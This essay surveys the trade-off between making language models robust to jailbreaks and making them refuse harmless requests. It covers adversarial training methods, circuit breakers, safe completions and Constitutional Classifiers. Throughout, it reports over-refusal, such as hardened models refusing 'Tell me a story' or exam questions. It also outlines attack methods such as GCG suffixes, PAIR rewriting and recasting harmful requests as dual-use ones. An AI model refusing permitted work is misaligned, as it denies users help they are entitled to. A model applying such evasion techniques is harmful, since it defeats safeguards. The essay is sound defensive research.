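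Disguising a request also tends to make the answer worse. Someone who alters an image only wants a wrong label, so they lose nothing, but a jailbreak writer needs a good answer from a model that has to work through the disguise. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. It scored 74.2% on the plain questions, 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. Guessing would score 25%, so the first disguise removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half.

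Instructions for a weapon are hard to grade, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then jailbroke them. Accuracy fell by up to 92%. If jailbroken models give poor answers, a safeguard can tolerate missing some attacks, and needn't refuse harmless requests that resemble them.

This advantage for the defender is shrinking. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, but only 7.7% for the stronger Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. They advise developers not to count on a meaningful loss when arguing that a model is safe.

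### A line drawn by policy

People nearly always agree on whether an unaltered picture shows a cat, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Rando and colleagues note that researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. These judges are less reliable than people, and people who aren't experts have trouble telling whether instructions for a bomb would work.

Developers also change which requests a model should refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes one such change, to OpenAI's policy on illegal behaviour. Under the old policy, models had to refuse any request that sought, or closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A model may now give a broad overview of the methods car thieves commonly use,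 so a refusal that was correct before may now be a false refusal.

Suppose a model refuses 300 of 1,000 borderline requests, and a strict policy forbids exactly those 300. The model's false-refusal rate is zero. If the developer adopts a looser policy that forbids only 100 of those 300, the same model makes 200 false refusals among 900 permitted requests, a rate of 22%. False-refusal rates from companies with different policies are therefore hard to compare, and a rise in the rate after hardening may be partly due to a stricter policy instead of greater robustness.

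If a policy doesn't make clear what is forbidden, a model may refuse more harmless requests. Zaremba and colleagues also found that ambiguous policies made attacks harder to stop. A policy that forbids less reduces refusals of harmless requests, but it also gives attackers access to the newly permitted material. The developer can justify that if the material adds little to what attackers could do anyway.

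### Partial answers

An image classifier has to pick a label, but a language model can give part of an answer. Yuan and colleagues show why choosing only between answering and refusing works badly. OpenAI's o3, trained to decide whether to refuse based on the user's apparent intent, fully answered a neutral technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge but refused a more suspicious wording of the same question. An attacker can get the answer by using the neutral wording, which a harmless user would also choose.

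Their alternative, safe completion, judges the answer instead of the request. In the first stage of training, the model learns to choose between answering fully, giving general guidance without operational detail, and declining while suggesting something safer. In the second stage, it receives a reward for each answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a dual-use request scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a general overview scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0.2 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. A bare refusal scores 1 for safety but may score 0 for helpfulness, in which case its reward is 0.

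Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. When only safe answers were compared, it was also slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts, and more helpful by over a point on a four-point scale on malicious ones.

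On 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless, the safe-completion model was as safe as the model trained to refuse and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's, and found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

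These prompts came from ordinary use, so the results don't show how safe completions hold up under adaptive attack. The helpfulness score also counts safe alternatives as helpful, though they may be no use to someone who needs the details. But partial answers should make each false alarm less harmful. In the earlier chemistry example, a safeguard refused 950 of 1,000 harmless dual-use prompts to stop 95% of attackers. If a general overview met half of those users' needs, the loss would equal 475 refusals. Attackers would get the same overview, since the safeguard can't distinguish them from harmless users.

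### Weaker models and verified users

An operator can also pass a suspicious request to a less capable model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, does this with flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, which at launch went to Claude Opus 4.8. A user with a harmless request then loses only the difference in quality between the two models' answers. Anthropic said that it had deliberately made the safeguards broad, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that most biology and chemistry requests would go to the weaker model.

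The clearest measurement of the resulting loss in performance comes from the next version. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same network, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and is open only to approved users. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's published results, reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer work. The cybersecurity safeguards caused the gap, although the tasks had no cybersecurity content. The two models resemble Zhang and colleagues' matched pair of image networks, except that their safeguards are outside the network.

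According to paddo, every attack that succeeded in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the weaker model. Falling back to a weaker model therefore limits the damage only if that model's best harmful answer is tolerable.

Anthropic also explained why robustness can lead to false alarms. It had at first hidden one set of Fable 5's safeguards from users. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, it said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, whereas hidden ones can target a narrower set of requests with very few false positives. Anthropic decided that hiding the safeguards was a mistake and made them visible. This is one company's explanation, not an experiment, but it matches the prediction from image classifiers.

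Many of the initial false alarms were avoidable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Everyday health and educational questions benefited most. Professionals gained less, as the help page still advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development because the safeguards catch a large share of dual-use questions. Some false alarms also cost users money, because Anthropic tries to discourage coordinated attacks by charging for certain requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything.

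Verifying who such professionals are can help them, because it reduces the overlap between their requests and an attacker's. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine could apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. The programmes do not help a student or an independent researcher without a qualifying organisation, and an attacker who steals a verified account gets the same access as its owner.

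### Which requests count

An image classifier's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is an average over balanced classes. Almost all requests to a chatbot are harmless, and most are far from the boundary with harmful ones, so an average over them can hide a large change among the few near that boundary. In the chemistry example, refusing 95% of the harmless dual-use prompts gave a false-refusal rate of only 0.095% across all traffic.

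Balanced figures can mislead in the opposite direction. Consider a safeguard that is 95% accurate on both harmful and harmless requests, the kind of balanced setting at which Pfrommer and colleagues compared classifiers. If a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones arrive in a day, it catches 95 harmful requests and refuses 50,000 harmless ones. To refuse fewer harmless requests, an operator would have to choose a much higher cutoff and miss more attacks. A ten-point loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore can't be read as ten more false refusals per hundred requests.

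Reports on Fable 5 show how much the choice of requests affects how often safeguards trigger. Anthropic said at launch that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the weaker model replace Fable 5 on roughly 8% of its tasks. Another tester, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

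The rate also depends on whether it is measured per session or per request. If each session had 20 requests and the safeguards triggered independently on each, a 5% rate per session would mean about 0.26% per request. Refusal rates on production traffic, such as the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report, include correct refusals, so they are not quite false-refusal rates.

If language models follow the precedent of image classifiers, hardening them against attacks will make them wrongly refuse more of the harmless requests that attackers can imitate. A test of this prediction has to measure refusals of those requests separately, before and after hardening.

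| Difference from images | Expected cost to harmless users | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers alter only harmful requests | No lower if the safeguard must catch the same share of attacks | The safeguard needn't protect harmless requests from tampering, except in prompt injection |
| No ε limits the rewording | Raises it | Rewording adds to the overlap only if harmless users write that way and the answer is still harmful |
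| The safeguard can read the answer and the conversation | Lowers it | Attackers can disguise answers or split up requests |
| Disguise spoils the attacker's answer | Lowers it | The loss is small for the strongest models |
| "Harmful" depends on a policy | Raises it if the policy is broad or vague, lowers it if narrow | A narrower policy also gives attackers more |
| Partial answers, weaker models and verified access are possible | Lowers the cost of each false alarm | Unverified users who need full answers still lose them |
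| Most traffic is harmless and far from the line | Lowers the average, but not the cost near the line | The average still shows how many users the safeguard affects |

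## What hardening a model's own refusals has cost

The most direct way to test whether hardening causes false refusals is to count one language model's refusals of harmless requests before and after training it to resist jailbreaks. For language models, the closest equivalent of Mądry's adversarial training began with R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024. R2D2 attacks the model during training and teaches it to refuse anyway.

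### A loss with three terms

R2D2 uses an attack called GCG, which searches for a string of tokens to append to a harmful prompt so that a chosen harmful answer becomes more likely. In the form that Xhonneux and colleagues give, training then minimises

loss = − log p(refusal | attacked prompt) + log p(harmful answer | attacked prompt) − log p(good answer | harmless prompt)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to a reply. The "toward" term, −log p(refusal), falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The "away" term, log p(harmful answer), falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. The "utility" term is ordinary training on harmless conversations, and it is the only one that penalises a model for refusing a harmless request.

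The away term is especially risky because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Training can keep reducing the loss by making a harmful answer ever less likely, long after the model has stopped giving it. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate, and that models stopped answering harmless requests when it went too far. They therefore limited how much the toward and away terms could contribute.

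The utility term serves the same purpose as the clean term in TRADES. Xhonneux and colleagues gave it a weight of 1 and the toward and away terms 0.5 each, and the ratio between these weights corresponds to the trade-off weight 1/λ. But TRADES computes both of its terms on the same pictures, so its clean term penalizes any clean picture that robustness pushes onto the wrong side of the boundary. In R2D2 the utility data are ordinary conversations, seven for every harmful prompt, and few of them resemble harmful requests, so a model can score well on all three terms while refusing harmless requests that do.

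Xhonneux and colleagues proposed two methods that need less computation and change the prompt's embeddings instead of searching for a string. One of them, continuous adversarial training (CAT), keeps the three terms. By their count, CAT needs 234,000 passes through the model and R2D2 needs about 166 million, roughly 700 times as many.

Their other method, CAPO, has no utility data. It compares the model with its original version, using

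loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

where h measures how far training has shifted the model from the harmful answer towards the refusal, on a logarithmic scale. With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, which means that the odds of a refusal over the harmful answer are e², or about 7.4, times the original odds. Moving further raises the loss again, so the model has no incentive to keep becoming more inclined to refuse.

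### Refusing to tell a story

To measure false refusals, Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 plainly harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", in the style of the harmful training prompts. The model that Mazeika and colleagues trained with R2D2 refused 23 of them.

Developers had missed this in earlier tests because they measured safety with the chat template, the fixed markers that surround a user's message in a real conversation, but measured usefulness on standard exams without it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the R2D2 model scored 61.7% without the template, slightly above the 60.3% of Zephyr-7B, a similar model without adversarial training. With the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, while Zephyr-7B refused none.

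The R2D2 model had also learned to refuse requests phrased as commands, because the harmful prompts in its training were mostly blunt commands. It refused both "Tell me a story" and "Tell me how to build a bomb", but answered both when the request began "Could you please". This also explains why the model could look useful in tests that did use the template, where the requests were worded politely.

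The table compares models before and after hardening. MT-Bench grades conversations on a ten-point scale, and PAIR is an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Each attack figure comes from 40 harmful prompts.

| Model | Harmless requests refused (of 40) | MMLU questions refused (of 5,700) | MT-Bench | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 0 | 0 | 7.28 | 75% | 87.5% |
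| R2D2 | 23 | 308 | 5.74 | 0% | 60% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 0 or 1 | 217 | 5.51 | 5% | 10% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 1 | 0 | 8.14 | 25% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 14 | 20 | 7.39 | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 4 | 2 | 7.53 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2B | 0 | 0 | 5.76 | 70% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 0 | 5 | 4.64 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 4.58 | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 0 | 6.74 | 87.5% | 90% |
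| Mistral-7B, CAT | 0 | 20 | 5.81 | 17.5% | 77.5% |

(Xhonneux and colleagues give R2D2's PAIR figure as 60% in one place and 40% in another. They also report that Zephyr with CAT answered 99% of the harmless requests, which is impossible with 40.)

Every hardened model lost quality on MT-Bench, by 0.6 to 1.8 points, but the number of false refusals varied widely. On Phi-3-Mini, CAT added 13 refusals of harmless requests and did nothing against the PAIR attack, while CAPO added three and stopped PAIR completely. Much of the increase under CAT must therefore be due to the method. The 40 harmless requests also miss some false refusals, since Zephyr with CAT answered nearly all of them but refused 217 exam questions.

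Xhonneux and colleagues also tried CAPO on Gemma-2B at seven settings of β and the size of the training attack. The results ranged from very robust models with no usefulness left to models that were slightly more useful than the original and less robust. This is the same adjustable trade-off as in image classification, with MMLU scores in place of clean accuracy. They did not count refusals at each setting, so it remains unknown how many false refusals come with a given gain in robustness.

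### Training without the main cue

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, measured false refusals with the harmless questions from XSTest. They also came close to testing the mechanism behind the trade-off in image classifiers, where an attacker erases a cue and a robust classifier has to do without it.

Yu and colleagues averaged a model's internal state over 500 harmful prompts and over 500 harmless ones, and called the difference between the averages the refusal feature. Four kinds of successful jailbreak shifted the internal state in roughly the opposite direction, making harmful prompts look more like harmless ones. When they restored the feature to its usual value for harmful prompts, the attacks mostly stopped working.

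Their training method, ReFAT, removes the refusal feature from harmful prompts during part of the training and teaches the model to refuse them anyway. The model then has to recognise harm from other cues. If those cues are poor, false refusals should rise. For each model, the table shows the share of harmless XSTest questions it answered and the success rates of two attacks.

| Training | Mistral-7B: XSTest answered | GCG | PAIR | Llama-3-8B: XSTest answered | GCG | PAIR |
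|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 92.4% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 97.2% | 27.1% | 29.9% |
| Refusal training without attacks | 88.4% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 96.4% | 28.3% | 29.1% |
| R2D2 | 80.0% | 22.7% | 39.5% | 90.2% | 22.5% | 19.4% |
| CAT | 83.6% | 19.9% | 45.7% | 96.6% | 11.8% | 16.1% |
| ReFAT | 88.4% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 97.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% |

After refusal training without attacks, Mistral-7B answered four percentage points fewer of the harmless questions. ReFAT caused the same loss but made the model far more robust, so here the loss came from teaching the model to refuse, and the added robustness didn't increase it. On Llama-3-8B, ReFAT caused no loss. R2D2 caused the largest loss on both models.

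These results are only weak evidence against the prediction that a robust model must refuse more. The test used 100 harmless questions from XSTest, and the training data included the other 150, so the models had trained on very similar ones. None of the attacks was designed to target ReFAT, and GCG still succeeded with prompts that pushed the model into another language or into slang. The refusal feature might also have more to do with deciding to refuse than with recognising harm. If so, removing it does not erase the cues that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

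### Large losses in answer quality

CAT worked well in practice, but it was unclear why changes to embeddings should protect a model against changes to words. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offered an explanation based on a simplified transformer. The model reads N worked examples of a linear rule and predicts the answer to a new one. Training perturbs the embedding of each example by up to ε. After training, an attacker alters the last M examples themselves by up to ρ each. Fu and Wang proved that the error under attack is at most a constant plus a multiple of

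(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

Each σ measures how much the embedding step stretches an input in one direction, and σ_min is the smallest of these values. Training with a larger ε lowers this limit, which fits the finding that training on embeddings helps against attacks on text. The limit is also lower if the embedding stretches all directions about equally. With ε = 1, the fraction is about 15 if two directions are stretched by 2 and 0.5, but 1 if both are stretched by 1.

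The theorem gives no lower limit on the error without an attack, so it can't show whether robustness must reduce usefulness. But it led Fu and Wang to ER-CAT, a version of CAT with an added penalty for uneven stretching. They tested both methods on six models and measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, correcting for length.

| Model | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT | GCG success, original | GCG success, CAT | GCG success, ER-CAT |
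|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% |

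CAT lowered the average win rate from 83% to 47%, and ER-CAT lowered it to 51%. Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better balance. On Vicuna and Mistral it kept far more usefulness than CAT for slightly less robustness, but on Llama-3.1 it was much worse than CAT. ER-CAT also gave the toward and away terms a weight of 0.1 instead of CAT's 0.5, which by itself should favour usefulness, so we can't isolate the effect of the new penalty from this comparison.

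These losses are much larger than the drops in XSTest answers that Yu and colleagues found, partly because the two tests measure different things. A win rate falls when a model refuses a question or answers it badly. Bad answers may matter more than refusals to a user with a harmless request. They also can't come from harmful and harmless requests looking alike, because few questions in a general test of helpfulness are close to the boundary between the two.

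### Circuit breakers

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist particular attacks. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead tried to disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful answers, whatever attack produced them. Their training has two parts. On harmful text, it pushes the model's internal state away from the original model's until the two are at right angles, which usually makes the output break down. On ordinary conversations, it penalises any distance from the original state. The second part serves as the utility term, and its weight rises during training from zero until it equals the first part's.

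Early results seemed to avoid the trade-off. Zou and colleagues averaged attack success over nine kinds of attack and plain harmful prompts. On Mistral-7B, the average fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, while the MT-Bench score fell only from 7.60 to 7.53. The R2D2 model averaged 31.7% and scored 6.00 on MT-Bench. On Llama-3-8B, attack success fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and MT-Bench from 8.05 to 8.00. Cygnet, a version that added other controls on internal states, averaged 0.8% and scored higher than the original model on both capability measures.

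Neither of those measures counts false refusals, where the results were less favourable. On WildChat conversations, circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral-7B and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3-8B. R2D2 refused 10.6%. For comparison, Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model from Anthropic, refused 20.6%. The training data for circuit breakers included XSTest, so a good score on that test would have been weak evidence that the models avoid false refusals.

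Stronger attacks later showed that the defence was not as robust as claimed, even though it had caused extra refusals. A defence that withstood such attacks might cause more.

### More reasoning, no adversarial training

Without any retraining, Zaremba and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason step by step before answering, increasing amounts of computing power to reason with, and attacked them at each level. On tasks with a clear rule, such as solving a sum while ignoring planted instructions to answer "42", attack success usually fell towards zero as reasoning increased. Extra reasoning also improves ordinary performance, so in these tests robustness and accuracy rose together. A version of o1 that accepts images also labelled both clean and attacked ones more accurately when it reasoned for longer, although the attacked images had been made to fool a different model.

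People also found o1-preview harder to break when it used more reasoning. Forty testers looked for prompts that made it violate its policies, without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. On average, they needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest.

Extra reasoning has weaknesses as a defense. One attack got o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to fool. Among runs at the same reasoning setting, the longest 5% were also more vulnerable than typical ones, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive thought. Testers' attacks still succeeded at the highest reasoning setting.

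The important exception is real misuse. Zaremba and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts that sought harmful help, learning from each failure, for up to 25 attempts. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning by the target model, usually by removing the sign of bad intent and asking for information that also has legitimate uses. For example, it turned a request for help hiding dangerous plans into a request to compare privacy tools. They attribute this to a mismatch between the grader, which counted any relevant information as a success, and the target model's policy, which allowed the rewritten request.

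The sums had a single right answer, and more reasoning helped the model find it. A question about privacy tools has no such answer, because harmless users ask it too. Reasoning alone can't reduce this overlap, which the statistical bound describes, so to stop these rewrites the model would have to refuse the harmless users as well. Zaremba and colleagues did not measure false refusals, so their study doesn't show whether a model that reasons for longer refuses more harmless requests.

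### Why comparing models gives conflicting answers

Much of the evidence for a trade-off in language models comes from comparing different models. Cui and colleagues, for example, found a correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates new test prompts, reports a similar correlation of 0.836.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared the rates of false refusals and of harmful answers to toxic prompts across 21 models with public weights. The correlation was −0.032, which is practically zero, whereas it should be strongly negative if stricter models refuse more of everything. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both, with 0.80% false refusals and 0.16% harmful answers, while Airavata-7B had high rates of both, at 40.7% and 11.7%.

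The two findings conflict less than they seem to:

- Airavata is an extreme case. Without it, the OR-Bench figures give a correlation of about −0.38, which is a moderate trade-off.
- Harmful answers are hard to grade. The two judge models agreed almost perfectly on false refusals (r = 0.990) but poorly on harmful answers (r = 0.356), and noisy grades pull any correlation towards zero.
- Cui and colleagues counted refusals of toxic prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful answers. A model that answers a toxic prompt by correcting its premise does poorly on the first measure and well on the second.
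- Cui and colleagues used the hard subset of OR-Bench, while Al Hasan and Biswas used the full set, on which many models refuse almost nothing.

Even with perfect measurements, comparing models can hide the trade-off between catching harmful requests and answering harmless ones, because models differ in how well they recognise harm as well as in how strict they are. Suppose that a model scores harmless requests around 0 and harmful ones around 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and refuses anything above 1. It refuses 15.9% of harmless requests and misses 15.9% of harmful ones. A better model scores harmful requests around 4 and refuses anything above 2, so both error rates are 2.3%. The better model makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, so a comparison of the two shows no trade-off. But lowering each model's cutoff by 0.5 to catch more harm raises false refusals from 15.9% to 30.9% in the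 weaker model and from 2.3% to 6.7% in the stronger one.

If several models recognise harm equally well but their developers choose different cutoffs for refusing, the correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones will be perfect, even if nobody has hardened any of the models. Each model has its own trade-off curve between the two kinds of refusal, and a comparison across models includes only one point from each curve.

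Some of the refusals in a measured rate can come from a separate classifier, not the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. A separate classifier had blocked 17.4%, and the model itself had refused only 6.2%. The measured rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Searching for typical refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8% across that study's prompts, but judges who read the answers put it at 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then helped.

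Both correlations also leave out jailbreaks. Cui and colleagues came closer to the right comparison by adding jailbreak defences to models and testing the defended models on OR-Bench. Many of the defences stopped most attacks but also made the models refuse significantly more harmless prompts.

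## What separate safeguard classifiers have cost

Instead of retraining a model, a developer can add a separate classifier to block harmful requests or answers. The classifier scores each conversation, and the operator blocks those that score above a chosen threshold. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case, because the company paid people to attack several versions and measured how much ordinary traffic each one refused.

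### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier for requests and another for answers. The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain English that names harmful topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as school chemistry and common medicines. A language model without safety training wrote example requests and answers on each topic. Sharma and colleagues then translated and paraphrased the examples and added known jailbreaks, so the classifiers would recognise the same content in many forms.

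The answer classifier has to score the text after each token, while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen, and it stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold. A harmless answer therefore has many chances to trigger a false alarm, since the average answer on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, was about 600 tokens long. For a later classifier, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token is less likely to block an answer.

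Some refusals of harmless requests are deliberate. Sharma and colleagues trained the request classifier to block any attempt to set up a coded conversation, whatever its content. The rule blocks people who invent a cipher for fun, but few harmless users do this, so it should add little to the average refusal rate.

### Three early versions

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. Testers tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high for harmful detail as one from a model without safeguards.

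The testers spent more than 3,000 hours testing the prototype, as estimated from usage logs, and submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, nearly all of which must have been harmless.

An improved version, with a longer list of harmless topics, more training data and new thresholds, refused about 1.74% of traffic, 25 times less than the prototype. Sharma and colleagues ran it on a tenth of the testers' prompts, and fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype. However, the testers had written those prompts to beat the prototype and never targeted the improved version, so it may be less robust than this test suggests.

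A third version covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or 19 conversations, and required 23.7% more computing power. It cut the success rate of automated attacks, including kinds left out of its training, from 86% to less than 5%. The attacks came from a collection prepared in advance, so this is weaker evidence than the test with human attackers.

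These three refusal rates do not form a trade-off curve, because the first two versions covered several kinds of weapon and the third covered only one. The 0.38-point figure also excludes refusals by the model itself. Only the prototype was tested for both refusal rate and resistance to human attackers, and it refused too often to be usable.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold plays the same role as the trade-off weight in TRADES. Operators usually set it by fixing the false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that the classifier blocks. They score a large set of harmless conversations and place the threshold so that only the chosen share scores above it. With 10,000 conversations and a rate of 0.1%, ten score above the threshold. The operators then count how many attacks score above it.

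Suppose a classifier gives harmless conversations an average score of 0 and disguised harmful ones an average of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold of 3.09, it blocks 0.1% of harmless conversations and catches 82% of the attacks. A better classifier, which gives the harmful conversations an average score of 5, catches 97% at the same threshold. The operator could instead raise the threshold to 4.09, still catch 82%, and block only 0.002% of harmless conversations. An operator can therefore use a better classifier to stop more attacks, refuse fewer harmless requests, or do some of both.

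Comparing classifiers at the same false-positive rate prevents a classifier from looking robust merely because it refuses more. But the rate holds only for conversations like those in the calibration set. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set a classifier to block 1% of 805 general instructions. It blocked 26% of a set of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, and 15% of a sample from OR-Bench. The threshold also depended on about eight of the 805 instructions, the 1% that were blocked.

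Sharma and colleagues set several limits to reduce this problem. For the chemical-weapons version, they tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within these limits:

- at most 0.5 points of added false positives on longer WildChat conversations
- at most 5% false positives on single WildChat requests
- at most 5 points of added false positives on OR-Bench.

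How strict a threshold needs to be also depends on how many successful attacks the operator can tolerate. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a harmful project in which every step must succeed. They assumed that a novice has a 95% chance of completing each step with a full answer and a 50% chance with a partial one. Their best tester's results suggested that an attacker facing the prototype would get a full answer 60% of the time and a partial one otherwise, which makes the chance per step 77%. For a ten-step project, the chance of success falls from 60% with full answers at every step to 7% with the prototype in place. A safeguard that often lets answers through might therefore still prevent most such projects. But the calculation treats the steps as independent, and a real attacker could go back and correct mistakes.

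### More detection at the same refusal rate

In vision, larger networks and more data raised clean and robust accuracy together. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern with safeguard classifiers. They trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and measured how many attacks each caught at a fixed false-positive rate. The larger classifiers caught more, and the performance of the larger request classifiers also dropped less on unfamiliar attacks. More training data improved detection substantially, and rewriting the examples in more ways generally helped too.

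Training examples of harmless topics mattered as much as examples of harmful ones. Adding them raised robustness by more than 40%, even though the training data included a general pool of harmless conversations. Sharma and colleagues think the examples helped the classifier separate attacks from the harmless requests that determine the threshold. If harmless requests score lower, the operator can lower the threshold and catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

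Sharma and colleagues got their best classifiers by starting from a model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, probably because it had less to unlearn about what counts as harmful. A model with that training may treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, whereas the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

Cunningham and colleagues also improved detection by combining a separate classifier with a probe. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the protected model's internal state, so it adds almost no computation. At a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, the combination stopped more attacks than either part alone, and more than two separate classifiers combined. The mistakes of the probe and the classifier were more independent than those of the two classifiers, so each could catch more of what the other missed.

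### Four systems under human attack

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems that combined these improvements. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards. Computing use is given relative to the first system.

| System | Computing cost | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
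|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer in context | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The vulnerability rate fell by 73% from the first system to the last, while the share of traffic refused stayed between 0.036% and 0.073%. This is the clearest evidence that a safeguard can become more robust without refusing more on average. The two-stage designs can be sensitive without refusing much because the first stage passes suspicious conversations to the second instead of blocking them. In the last system, the first-stage probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, but the system refused only 0.05%.

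Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points of the 2025 version, which suggests that refusals fell by 87%. It is fairer to compare the 0.05% with the 0.073% refused by the first system in the table, their own implementation of the older design, which gives a fall of about a third. The last system refused slightly more than the two before it, though its vulnerability rate was lower.

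Testers found few vulnerabilities, which limits the evidence for the gain in robustness. If the first and last systems were equally robust, chance alone would produce a fall this large about one time in seven. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries. If they were only as robust as the first system, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and for the last two systems Anthropic replaced half the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with grading guides. Those changes should have helped the attackers, so they probably don't explain the fall.

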